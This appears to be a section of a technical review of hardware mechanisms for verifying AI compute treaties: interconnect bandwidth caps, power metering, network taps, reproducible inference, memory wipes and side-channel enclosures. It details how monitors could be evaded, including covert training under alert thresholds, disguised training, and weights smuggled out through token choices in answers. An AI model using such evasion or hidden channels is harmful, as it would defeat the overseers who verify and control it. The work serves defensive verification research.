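Some of these penalties are avoidable. Over 640 exchanges, the penalty for 4-bit updates grew to 86 percent because the sites and the central hub applied slightly different changes. It disappeared when the hub applied the same rounded update as the sites, which required no extra bandwidth. A verifier could not rely on occasionally interrupting the links either, since missing 10 percent of the exchanges raised the error by only about 2.4 percent.

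Reddy also found that a language model with 70 million parameters tolerated 1-bit updates early in training, though the tiny model did not tolerate them when trained to completion. These models are far too small to show what a frontier run would need. An owner restricted to single racks would have to coordinate about 88 copies to reach 10^26 operations in six months, which could be much harder than coordinating four. Keeping groups small therefore makes a cap more useful, though evasion would still be possible.

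### What inference needs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a cap on two servers, each with two A100s. They measured the traffic between the servers after the models had loaded:

| Workload | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|
| Answering text questions | About 10 kilobytes per second on average |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 kilobytes per second |
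| Ordinary training | 2–3 gigabytes per second |
| DiLoCo training with an exchange every 500 steps | Bursts of 150–200 megabytes per second |

Video produced less traffic than images because each clip took longer to compute. All the inference workloads stayed below the proposed cap of 1 megabyte per second, but the DiLoCo run clearly exceeded it.

The result does not scale easily to a full rack. If one server with two A100s produced the image traffic, 72 accelerators working at the same rate would produce about 25 megabytes per second. Compressing the images would help, but a cap of 1 megabyte per second per rack would probably still restrict image services. The cap would have to depend on how many accelerators were in the group and what service they provided.

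Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 accelerators running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, would need about 1.4 megabytes per second for text. Ordinary training of the same model would need roughly 270 gigabytes per second, about 190,000 times as much. The 2,000-fold saving from low-communication training would reduce this gap to about 100-fold, so a cap set just high enough for text would slow such training by about that factor.

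That is still a strong restriction, but it has little margin. Another tenfold improvement in training methods would leave training about ten times slower. The margin is already narrower for smaller models, because their updates are smaller while the amount of user text stays the same. Compressing the text would allow a lower cap and recover some of the margin.

The size of the groups could also cause problems. DeepSeek's V3 report describes a deployment that uses at least 320 H800s together to generate answers. A cap around each eight-accelerator server would make that arrangement impractical, though a rack of newer accelerators could hold the whole model. Some services also move a conversation's stored working data between servers, a case Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test.

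Loading a model needs an exception to the cap, because at 1 megabyte per second the 810 gigabytes of Meta's largest Llama 3 model would take more than nine days to enter a rack. One suggestion is to put the weights on a server that the verifier trusts, check them, and then send them to the group at full speed. This fast route should carry data only into the group, since groups could otherwise exchange training updates whenever it opened.

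The prototype measured traffic with software on the prover's own machines, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe as trivially spoofable. A prover could also avoid its alerts by sending data more slowly. The alerts would trigger if traffic stayed above 1 megabyte per second or if a server sent more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. The DiLoCo run was easy to detect because it sent its updates in fast bursts. A 4-bit update for its 8-billion-parameter model would be only 4 gigabytes, so a server could send one every two hours without triggering the hourly alert. If the 500 steps between updates took 1.4 hours to compute, this would slow training by only about 40 percent.

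A physical gateway would be harder to deceive because its speed would not depend on the prover's reports. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also mention a 2026 prototype by Amodo, which limits each tray's bandwidth with a programmable network processor. In a rack that already has such processors, this would be easier to install than a new device on every cable, but the verifier would have to trust the processor's firmware.

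### Reinforcement learning and smaller training runs

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Most of the computation is inference. The groups of chips that generate the attempts receive the latest weights and send back text, so their work looks much like serving users with a model that is updated often. A single rack could calculate the weight updates, so this step would not need fast links between racks. The start-up Prime Intellect used a similar division of work to train its 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 model over the internet in 2025.

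A strict cap could still slow the updates. Sending the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 1 megabyte per second takes 39 hours at 16 bits per parameter, or about ten hours at 4 bits. But if the owner could use the fast route for loading models, they could load each update as a new version of an approved service. The verifier would have to limit how often the weights changed or check where each version came from. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that bandwidth limits may not be effective against reinforcement learning.

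They raise the same concern about LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If the added weights amounted to 1 percent of a 70-billion-parameter model, a full synchronisation would transfer 2.8 gigabytes and take 47 minutes at 1 megabyte per second. With an exchange every 500 steps, or 1.4 hours, the cap would not slow the run.

Some training would not need to send data through the gateway. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which one NVL72 rack could perform in about 17 months at the speed assumed earlier. Adapting an existing model usually takes far less computation.

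## Metering power to infer what a chip is doing

A cap on the links between racks has no effect on training that stays inside one rack. Power metering is harder to avoid, because every calculation uses electricity. A technician could clamp a sensor around a power cable without opening the accelerator, changing its firmware or slowing it down. The verifier would then have to infer from a single fluctuating reading what the chip was computing.

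### How training and inference use power

In a large training run, accelerators draw high power while they compute gradients and less while they exchange them. According to earlier research cited in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), this cycle typically repeats about once a second, with computation filling 55–80 percent of it and power falling by about 30 percent during the exchange. The accelerators wait for one another, so their power rises and falls together. The combined swing of 10,000 synchronised chips is therefore 10,000 times that of one chip, compared with only about 100 times for 10,000 unrelated chips, whose swings mostly cancel out.

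Inference follows users' demand and has no such shared rhythm. The model first processes many of the prompt's tokens at once, in a short burst of intense computation. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and the chip draws less power because it spends much of that time waiting for memory. Requests start and finish at different times, and the server regroups them at every step.

On a single accelerator, the clearest sign of training is a brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's weights. Power dips because this step depends mainly on memory speed. Inference has no equivalent, according to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026).

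### Where to put the meter

A meter close to the chip can register these brief dips, but the verifier would need a great many meters. Further from the chip, power supplies smooth the signal and other equipment adds to it. Some supercomputers already have meters at the server level. *HPC HW Power Monitoring* describes one built into Atos machines that measures each server blade's power 1,000 times a second. The last column below assumes GB200 racks.

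| Place | Readings per second | What the meter can register | Meters for 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator's supply cable | 200,000 to 10 million in recent experiments | Steps within one training cycle | 100,000 |
| Server or tray | About 1,000 | The training cycle and longer dips, mixed with CPUs and fans | 25,000 |
| Rack | About 10 | The training cycle | 1,389 |
| Building feed | About 10 | The training cycle, mixed with everything else on site | One or a few |

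Even a slow meter must be fast enough to separate the high and low phases of the cycle. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, they detected only 32 percent of training runs, down from nearly all, because each reading blended the two phases. A meter that records only total energy use therefore could not detect the cycle.

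The existing flexHEG prototype also measures power. Petrie and Aarne describe it as an added component that takes high-resolution measurements from outside the accelerator. The test results below come from other groups working in 2026.

### Telling whether a chip is busy

A verifier might use a power meter to support three claims, each harder to support than the last: that a chip is busy, that it is training a model rather than serving users, and that it is running only the job its owner declared.

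Power metering can easily show that a chip is busy, because an A100 accelerator draws roughly 60–100 watts when idle and about 370 watts under a heavy training load. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates metering as ready to use for this coarse detection. It cites the language model BLOOM, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, only slightly more than one GB200 rack draws today, so a large undeclared data centre should be easy to detect from its electricity bill.

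High power use does not show that the work is AI. Climate simulations and financial models can keep the same chips just as busy.

### Telling training from inference

Gargiulo and Kulp tested a probe on a single accelerator's power cable. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings from the chips' own sensors, including power, temperature and memory use. Both groups trained software to classify the recordings. Kimpson and colleagues instead looked for the once-per-second cycle in simulated data-centre power.

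| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One H200 | Nine models of Nvidia chip, in groups of up to eight | Simulated data centre |
| Readings per second | 10 million | 1 | 20 |
| Sample | 930 recordings of five seconds each | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours | 200 five-minute recordings per class |
| Classes | Training, inference, other | Training or not | Training or inference, each with smaller training jobs in the background |
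| Result | 97% correct | 98.2% correct | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms |
| Tested on unfamiliar AI models? | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| Tested on unfamiliar chips? | No | Yes, over 99% correct on each | Not applicable |

These are strong results, but each has a gap. Gargiulo and Kulp's 17 language models only read text during the inference recordings and generated none, so the classifier's accuracy on those recordings is weak evidence of how well it would work while a chatbot produces its answers. In later tests on recordings of a different model reading prompts, one version of their classifier mistook 2.4 percent of the recordings for training, and another version mistook all of them.

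Rahman and Tajdari covered many more kinds of inference, and their classifier worked on chip models that were not in its training data. That data had to be varied, because classifiers trained on a single consumer chip were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips. But power was only one of the nine readings they used, and all nine came through software that the chips' owner could alter. The study therefore shows how much information these readings contain, but it doesn't show that a verifier could trust them.

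The simulation is the only one of the three that addresses a whole data centre. Its model of training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. A regular cycle can also have causes other than training. Servers that only process prompts and large batches of offline inference may both produce one. On one A100, the chip's own power management created a cycle that repeated about 0.4 times per second.

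The evidence supports using power metering to distinguish training from inference on individual accelerators when the verifier has representative examples of both. The prediction that this will also work for racks and buildings is promising, but nobody has yet tested it on a real multi-accelerator run.

### Checking the declared job

A verifier could look for cheating without having examples of it by learning what permitted work looks like. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an inspector could record a chip's power draw while reviewing its code, then later check that the power draw stayed close to this baseline.

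Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 running a small model with 168 million parameters. The method had three steps:

1. Record the chip reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle, and fit a statistical model to these recordings.
2. Use separate recordings of permitted work to set a threshold, so that only 5 percent of them look more unusual than the threshold allows.
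3. Compare each new five-second stretch with the threshold, and raise an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches exceed it.

The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of the stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, though it had no examples of training to learn from. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference. The episodes lasted five seconds to four minutes, and the check typically took three seconds to raise an alarm.

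Only one false alarm occurred in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour. The false-alarm rate while serving users could therefore be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip per day would mean more than 4,000 an hour in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

The baseline is the weakest part of the method. If it leaves out a permitted workload, the check usually raises constant alarms, which inspectors would notice. But if the owner trains a model while inspectors are recording the baseline, the check can fail without any sign. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of threshold recordings completely hid one kind of disguised training. The check still caught ordinary training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and test the monitor with examples that closely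 resemble permitted work.

The baseline also has to cover several days, because one recorded in a single session flagged 29 percent of the same permitted work on other days. A commercial service runs many models under changing demand, so inspectors would have to record every type of work. Kimpson's experiment is good evidence that the method can work for one chip with one model, but it is far from showing that a data centre is running only what its owner declared. An alarm would mean the chip had done something undeclared, which might not be training.

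### How much work a meter could miss

Power is a poor measure of the amount of computation, because the energy needed for each operation varies. On an A100, changing the number format altered it by a factor of 13.5, and changing the data by almost two. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work this uncertainty could conceal. In simplified form:

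hidden operations per second = (uncertainty in the power of declared work + uncertainty in background power) ÷ energy per hidden operation

Suppose the owner declares work that uses 42 percent of an A100's capacity of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Each operation takes between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so the declared work could draw from 144 to 287 watts. Background power adds another 41 watts of uncertainty to this 143-watt range, for a total of 184 watts. The least energy-intensive operations use 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts could power about 360 trillion hidden operations per second, or 116 percent of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the chip processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast.

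This is a worst case that real software might not reach. In a practical test, the researchers hid work equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity while keeping its total energy use within what the declared job could explain. That is still far too much hidden work for a treaty that limits computation.

If the verifier repeated the declared work on its own chips, the worst case would fall to 34 percent. It would fall further, to 7.1 percent, if hidden work needed as much energy as the real language-model calculations the researchers measured, and to 5.9 percent if the verifier could also exclude the power an idle chip draws. These reductions require the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, which affects its voltage. Without it, repeating the work would leave the worst case at about 100 percent. No method of checking the clock speed is ready for use.

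Even 5.9 percent is a lot in a large data centre. If it applied equally to 100,000 accelerators, the owner could hide the work of 5,900. At 10^15 operations per second each, those 5,900 would perform 10^26 operations in about six and a half months.

### The cost of disguising training

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that many methods of this kind look easy to deceive. An owner might make training 20 percent slower so that it looks like inference, and a state could tolerate that delay. Gargiulo and Kulp measured larger slowdowns. They tried four ways of disguising training, which reduced its speed by 28–69 percent. To finish on time, the owner would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many accelerators.

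Accepting this drawback did not guarantee that a disguise would work. The classifier caught three of the four disguises at least 99 percent of the time, even though it had seen no examples of the one being tested. It caught the fourth, which spread small updates thinly through ordinary inference, only 48–88 percent of the time, depending on the AI model. A rule that searched for the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 percent. But the researchers designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so it may not work as well against one they have not thought of.

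Rahman and Tajdari let the evader and the classifier adapt to each other over five rounds. When the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, its best disguise escaped detection 94 percent of the time. After the researchers retrained the classifier on other disguises, it caught the ones from this round, which it had not seen before, 43–87 percent of the time. An owner with a copy of the classifier would therefore have a considerable advantage until the verifier updated it. This is a problem for a treaty, because a state would probably insist on examining any device that monitored its chips.

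At the building level, an owner would have to hide the regular cycle itself. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways to do this, and only extreme irregularity in the training schedule worked well. The most effective version hid 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but a day of metering still exposed 87 percent of the runs. Most of the remaining 13 percent would have escaped detection however long the meter ran. In a real test with a very small model, the irregular schedule required 93 percent more computation to reach the same quality. Nobody has measured how much extra computation a frontier model would need.

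The simulation did not include training that leaves some chips out of step with others. With the low-communication methods described earlier, racks could run out of step and exchange updates only occasionally, so their power swings would partly cancel at the building feed. A meter on each rack would probably work better against these methods, because the accelerators within a rack still have to synchronise.

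### Comparing power with other measurements

Petrie and Aarne consider power use hard to falsify without physical changes, and suggest using it to check other measurements. The owner can forge a chip's own readings with software, and may be able to falsify those from the management module, but a meter outside the owner's control would still measure the electricity the chips used.

During training, power should fall when the accelerators exchange gradients, and a record of network traffic should show a burst of data at the same moment. An owner who disguised the power cycle would also have to disguise the traffic and keep the two consistent every second for months. None of these experiments combined an outside power meter with an independent traffic record, so the benefit of comparing the two is plausible but unmeasured.

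The verifier must also know that the meter covers all the electricity. Kimpson's probe missed the current that the H200 drew through its PCIe slot. At the rack or building level, inspectors would have to look for extra cables and hidden batteries.

### Batteries and power smoothing

Batteries or capacitors could hide the training cycle without slowing the chips. They would discharge while the chips computed and recharge while the chips exchanged data, so a meter on the grid side would register a steady load. The owner would pay for the equipment, its wear and some lost energy.

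Many owners have an innocent reason to install power-smoothing equipment, because the power swings of large training runs can strain the electricity grid. A verifier therefore could not treat a steady reading as evidence of cheating. In the simulations, smoothing out half of the swing reduced the detection rate by at most two percentage points. Removing at least 90 percent of the swing at around one cycle per second cut the rate to between 45 and 63 percent. Storage large enough to flatten the load completely would leave no power swings for the meter to detect.

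The verifier can solve this by metering the power between the storage and the chips. In an NVL72 rack with storage in its power shelves, the meter could go on the bus bar. Kimpson and colleagues also suggest metering the storage itself, since it would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. But instead of a single meter at the building feed, the verifier would need one in every rack, or in every tray if the storage was there, and would have to protect each from the owner's engineers.

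### What a meter could reveal about a model

Rahman and Tajdari argue that their readings protect privacy because they contain no weights, training data or code. A verifier might still infer some of this information from physical signals. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks, and others that reconstructed users' text. One of the attacks measured the magnetic field around an accelerator's power cable, as Gargiulo and Kulp's own probe does.

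A slow meter would reveal less, but it could still show the length of the training cycle, which depends on the size of the model, the amount of data in each step and how the owner divides the work among the chips. With months of readings, a competitor could also learn when each run started, how long it lasted and how often it failed. Checking a declared job would expose more, because inspectors would have to review the code while recording the baseline.

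The verifier could reduce these risks by measuring no faster than necessary. Gargiulo and Kulp's accuracy fell by only about two percentage points when they cut the sampling rate from 10 million readings a second to 38,000. The owner would need assurance that the device was not secretly sampling faster, which a simple electrical filter in front of the sensor could provide by removing the faster signals. With a sharp filter, a meter would need about 3.4 readings a second instead of two to detect the once-per-second training cycle. A guarantee processor could also reduce the risks by analysing the readings on site and reporting only alarms.

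## Recording all traffic at the data centre's edge

The traffic that crosses a data centre's boundary is more direct evidence of what the chips are computing than power readings are, because it includes users' questions, the models' answers and the operators' commands. A verifier can collect it with network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data on a link. Some taps receive the data and send it on, so they can also change it.

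The edge is the cheapest place to install taps. Cankaya estimates that taps there would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's total cost, compared with 0.2–1.5 percent for taps on the much faster links inside. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million at the edge and $20–150 million inside. The edge estimate assumes that total traffic there is no more than about 100 times the volume of users' requests and answers, a ratio that still needs to be measured.

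The most detailed design is the Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues published in April 2026. It requires no changes to the accelerators. The verifier receives hashes of everything that enters or leaves the data centre, while the owner keeps the data itself. The verifier can later demand the data behind any hash and have someone repeat the computation that supposedly produced it.

### The path of one packet

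A user's question reaches the data centre in encrypted packets. Each packet has a payload, which contains part of the question, and headers, which contain delivery information. In the usual arrangement, a packet goes through five steps:

1. The data centre's existing gateway decrypts the packet and passes it to the Secure Gateway Device.
2. A component called an active warden overwrites every header field that the sender could have chosen freely. It sets unused padding to zero and gives other fields random values.
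3. The warden holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between packets cannot carry a message.
4. A hash processor computes one hash for the payloads of a group of packets and sends only that hash to the verifier.
5. The packet continues to a server, which produces the answer. The answer returns along the same route in reverse.

The header fields offer a simple way to smuggle data. A computer that opens a connection picks a port number from a range of about 28,000, so its choice can hide almost 15 bits in each new connection. The warden replaces the port number and keeps a table of its replacements so that replies still reach the right program.

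Some data centres also encrypt traffic between the gateway and the servers. The device would then hash the encrypted payloads, and the owner would store the keys for later checks.

### Avoiding a processor that both sides must trust

Rival states would struggle to agree on a chip they both trust, so the design has each side use its own processors and lets the other side check what those processors send. The checks rely on passive optical splitters, which duplicate the signal in a fibre. The simplest splitters are fibres with their glass cores fused together, which inspectors can examine with a microscope.

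Because the verifier supplies the hash processor, the owner might fear that it would send out pieces of a model disguised as hashes. A splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the processor sends, which the owner checks by calculating the same hashes independently. The processor could still signal through small changes in timing or brightness, so the owner's device receives each hash and retransmits it on a regular schedule. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that this device has not altered the hashes.

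The warden's random numbers need similar protection, because anyone who controlled them could use them to send messages. The owner's and verifier's devices each choose a number and commit to it before either reveals its choice. The devices then combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. Neither side can steer the result, because neither knows the other's number when it commits to its own. The devices prepare these numbers in advance, and both sides check the warden's output to confirm that the warden uses them in the agreed order.

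The hashes could reveal short answers. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip might be able to guess a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing about 100 packets together.

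### Demanding the data behind a hash

To answer a challenge, the owner has to know which data went into each hash. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the model gives two answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second.

If the verifier challenges that hash, the owner sends both prompts and the recorded answers to a separate verification facility. The facility runs the model again, packs the output into the same 150 packets and hashes them. If the new hash matches, the declared computation can account for the traffic. The verifier sees the result but not the prompts, the answers or the model.

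The owner has to store a great deal of data. Cankaya and colleagues consider 100,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with about 200 bytes of formatted text per token. That is 40 gigabytes a second, or 1,260 petabytes a year. A year's data would fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes, costing about €22.5 million in total. The estimate is deliberately high, and compression or more efficient packing could reduce it greatly.

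The verifier needs to check only a small part of this data, because random checks work here as they do for broken seals. In a system overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety research organisation, Cankaya calculates that if one computation in 1,000 breaks the rules, 3,000 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding a violation, however large the data centre is. But the data centre in Cankaya's example, with 200,000 accelerators, handles about 17 billion requests a day, so one in 1,000 would still be 17 million requests a day.

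Even if the hashes match, the accelerators may have done other work. If the declared work used 60 percent of their capacity, the owner could have used the rest to train a secret model without sending anything through the device. Cankaya and colleagues accept this limitation. They aim to stop the results of secret work from leaving the data centre, and would use other measurements to check for the work itself.

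### Hiding a message in a model's answers

The largest remaining leak is the text that the data centre generates for its users. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server uses a random number to choose one. If the verification facility uses the same random number, it should normally choose the same token. Small rounding differences occasionally change the choice, so the verifier has to tolerate some mismatches. The owner can exploit this tolerance by picking tokens that encode a hidden message.

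Cankaya and colleagues put the capacity of this channel at about 0.1 bits per token. They base the figure on tests by Rinberg and colleagues, who found that less than 0.5 percent of the theoretical maximum of about 17 bits per token could escape detection. For 200,000 accelerators, the total leak is:

200,000 accelerators × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits per second

A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so it could leave in about 2.3 days. Without replay, it could leave in about 20 minutes at the theoretical maximum rate.

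The estimate assumes that every accelerator is busy and that the owner controls every answer. Even so, it is a serious weakness. A secret training run would take weeks or months, so a few more days to extract the model would hardly matter. The other channels that Cankaya and colleagues estimate are much smaller:

| Hidden channel | Capacity | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens in answers | 40 megabits per second | 2.3 days |
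| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond period, on one 100-gigabit link | About 1.9 kilobits per second | About 130 years |
| Answers cut short by fake hardware failures | About 1.2 kilobits per day | More than 17 million years |

The order in which the device releases packets from different users could carry far more information than the number of packets could. The warden would therefore have to put the connections in a fixed order and send a fixed number of packets for each.

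Small secrets are harder to contain than models. A 30-kilobyte report on a secret experiment could leave in less than a hundredth of a second at 40 megabits per second, and in about two minutes through the packet counts. The device also does not limit hidden messages going in, because users can write anything in their prompts.

### Making inference reproducible

The leak through answers exists because computers round numbers. A computer that keeps three digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. Accelerators add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they process together.

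If the verification facility could repeat the additions in the same order, it would get exactly the same answer. The verifier would no longer have to tolerate mismatches, and the owner would lose most of this channel. Cankaya's overview lists what the owner would have to record:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights
- how the owner divided the model among the chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests in each batch

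Only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference, so the record would be small.

Progress on reproducibility has been quick. Cankaya and colleagues cite 2025 work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab and by Cankaya showing that many inference systems already give identical results if the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. In April 2026, DeepSeek released code for its V4 model that gives the same result whatever the batch size, apparently with little loss of speed. Removing the effect of batch size is especially useful for verification because it stops the owner from choosing a batch size to get a particular token. Cankaya has also reproduced the rounding of a 4-billion-parameter model in software, without the original type of chip, but the program is a proof of concept and not yet efficient.

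When Cankaya posted the overview for comment on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that exact replay would require the owner to freeze and constantly recheck an entire collection of software, some of it closed. Cankaya replied that reproducible inference was already normal and that developers wanted it for their own reasons, such as stable training. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the previous ones. The evidence supports the reader's distinction, and replay looks practical for checking a chatbot's answers but remains an open problem for frontier training runs.

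Cankaya and colleagues also suggest letting the warden choose the tokens. A server would send the warden about 50 likely candidates and wait for its choice, which would add microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds. The owner could no longer hide a message in the choice of tokens, but every answer would depend on the warden. It would have to make 400 million choices a second for 200,000 busy accelerators.

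### From simulation to hardware

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in software but have not built it. Their Python program handled about 39 megabits per second, while the 100,000 accelerators in their example would produce 320 gigabits per second, about 8,000 times as much. Python is slow, so this result is a poor guide to the speed of dedicated hardware. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, with parts that cost less than the engineers' time.

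Most of the parts already exist. The German stock exchange used 60 commercial devices to tap and timestamp its network traffic. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to act as an active warden, and it could handle a 100-gigabit link. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 12 hashing circuits could process 410 gigabits per second and fit in about 13 percent of an FPGA that costs around $4,000.

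The combination is untested. The Rice warden was designed on the assumption that one party could trust the device. Building a warden directly into an FPGA's circuits would avoid software that an attacker could exploit, but nobody has done this yet. Security specialists have not tried to defeat the complete design. The design works only if the owner has no other way to communicate with the accelerators, and Cankaya and colleagues leave the physical isolation of the site to others.

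### The device within a larger inspection system

The Secure Gateway Device would be one part of a larger system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, including one based on network taps, and divides the task into smaller goals. The device would help a verifier check that declarations are accurate and that a known data centre is not doing undeclared work. Others would have to decide whether the declared work was allowed and search for secret data centres.

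Cankaya's MIRI overview uses taps as its main source of evidence, but the checking would happen in an isolated auditing room on the same site. The owner would take confidential data there instead of sending it to an outside facility. At least three computers would repeat the work, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. A result could leave the room only if all of them agreed.

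These computers would need fast accelerators, which neither side can fully trust. A small trusted processor would therefore give an accelerator the prompt but not the answer the owner had claimed, so that the accelerator would have to do the calculation rather than copy the answer.

The auditing room creates a new risk for the owner, because the verifier's computer would handle model weights and customers' data. Even a leak of a few bits could matter. The room could be as small as three racks, which makes it easier to guard than a whole data centre, but every monitored site would need one.

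A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof might eventually replace the room by letting the owner prove that a model produced an answer without showing the verifier the weights. In one published test, a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds on one accelerator. At that speed, 100 accelerators could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the day's computations broke the rules. However, these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, and nobody has shown how to make them efficiently reproduce an accelerator's exact rounding.

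The overview also proposes moving the taps closer to the chips. For inference, each monitored group could be limited to a few hundred accelerators, so an owner who secretly combined several groups for training would have to send data through the taps. Declared training would need a larger group or taps on the fast internal links. Training across several data centres is even harder to monitor, because far more data crosses the edge. Cankaya suggests checking random samples of that traffic, and expects larger data centres to reduce the need to train across several sites.

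False alarms could undermine the system, because a failed check might mean cheating, a software bug or a random memory error. A second reader of the draft warned that an owner could pass off cheating as false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them. Cankaya proposes extensive testing and an agreed procedure for investigating failures, but leaves the details of the procedure open.

### Amodo Design's hardware tests

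The engineering company Amodo Design is building the closest thing to a hardware demonstration. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the second half of 2026, describes a pilot that combines network taps with replay on a rack of H200s. The replay method, DiFR, allows for small numerical differences. The pilot should show whether taps and replay work together on real servers, but the company has not yet reported results.

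Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports results for a related technique that could make secret training harder. The verifier sends a starting number, and the server uses it to fill its memory with calculated values. The verifier then asks for values from random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. In the test of ordinary server memory, the processor could calculate about 41,000 hashes in that time, but recreating a missing value would take at least 65,536. A server that replies in time must therefore have stored the values, which leaves little room for anything else.

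Amodo estimates from tests on H200 hardware that wiping a GB200 tray would take 43 minutes, excluding its disks. Wiping 15 terabytes of disk storage as well could take more than 24 hours, because the test drive slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes. The owner would also have to wipe all connected machines at the same time, since data could otherwise move from one to another. Keeping disks out of the trays would make frequent wipes much more practical.

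Wipes would be far more useful if inference were reproducible. At 16 bytes per parameter, a training copy of a 70-billion-parameter model is about 1.1 terabytes. With a leak of 40 megabits per second, the owner could smuggle it out in 2.6 days, before a weekly wipe, and then bring it back hidden in users' prompts. If reproducible inference reduced the leak a hundredfold, smuggling out the copy would take more than eight months.

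## Enclosing a whole group of racks

Cankaya and colleagues leave it to others to ensure that no data bypasses the network taps. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, this requires limiting side channels, which are physical routes for data other than the monitored cables.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (May 2026) proposes isolating hardware that is already in use. Technicians would build a sheet-metal enclosure around each pod, a group of racks wired together as one computing unit, and add power-line filters, noise generators and sensors. Guards would control access to the site, and inspectors would arrive unannounced. Unlike the sealed enclosures around single servers, these are meant to contain signals, and they would have doors for maintenance. MIRI's governance team published the proposal after a three-week survey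 of existing research, and nobody has built the system.

### Tolerating a few kilobits per second

MIRI does not try to stop all hidden communication. It would tolerate a few kilobits per second, because AI models are too large to move at that speed. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, contains 560 billion bits:

560 billion bits ÷ 5,000 bits per second = 112 million seconds, or about three and a half years

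Training across pods would be just as impractical. Even with low-communication methods that cut traffic 2,000-fold, a 5-kilobit-per-second link would make the 70-billion-parameter training run described earlier about 22,000 times slower.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from theft by states, uses the same principle. It would use hardware to limit how fast data can leave the most sensitive areas. According to the draft, this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and other controls are necessary if it is not.

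The same condition applies to MIRI's proposal. At 5 kilobits per second, an owner could send 54 megabytes a day, or roughly nine million words of text. Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block every bit is probably futile, and they worry most about hidden computation with a very short result. The enclosure therefore cannot replace checks on how much work the accelerators do.

The limit also has to cover the whole site. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators in NVL72 racks would have about 174 pods of eight racks. If each pod leaked 5 kilobits per second, the total would be 870 kilobits per second, enough to move the 70-billion-parameter model in about a week. MIRI's design includes an outer perimeter around the data centre, but the verifier would have to set a separate limit there, below the sum of the pods' limits.

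Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 40 megabits per second could leave through the monitored cables, hidden in the models' answers. Even 870 kilobits per second is small by comparison, so until inference is exactly reproducible, better shielding would do little to keep a large model inside the enclosure.

### How much a hidden channel can carry

The Shannon–Hartley formula from information theory gives the maximum rate at which any channel can carry data:

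C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

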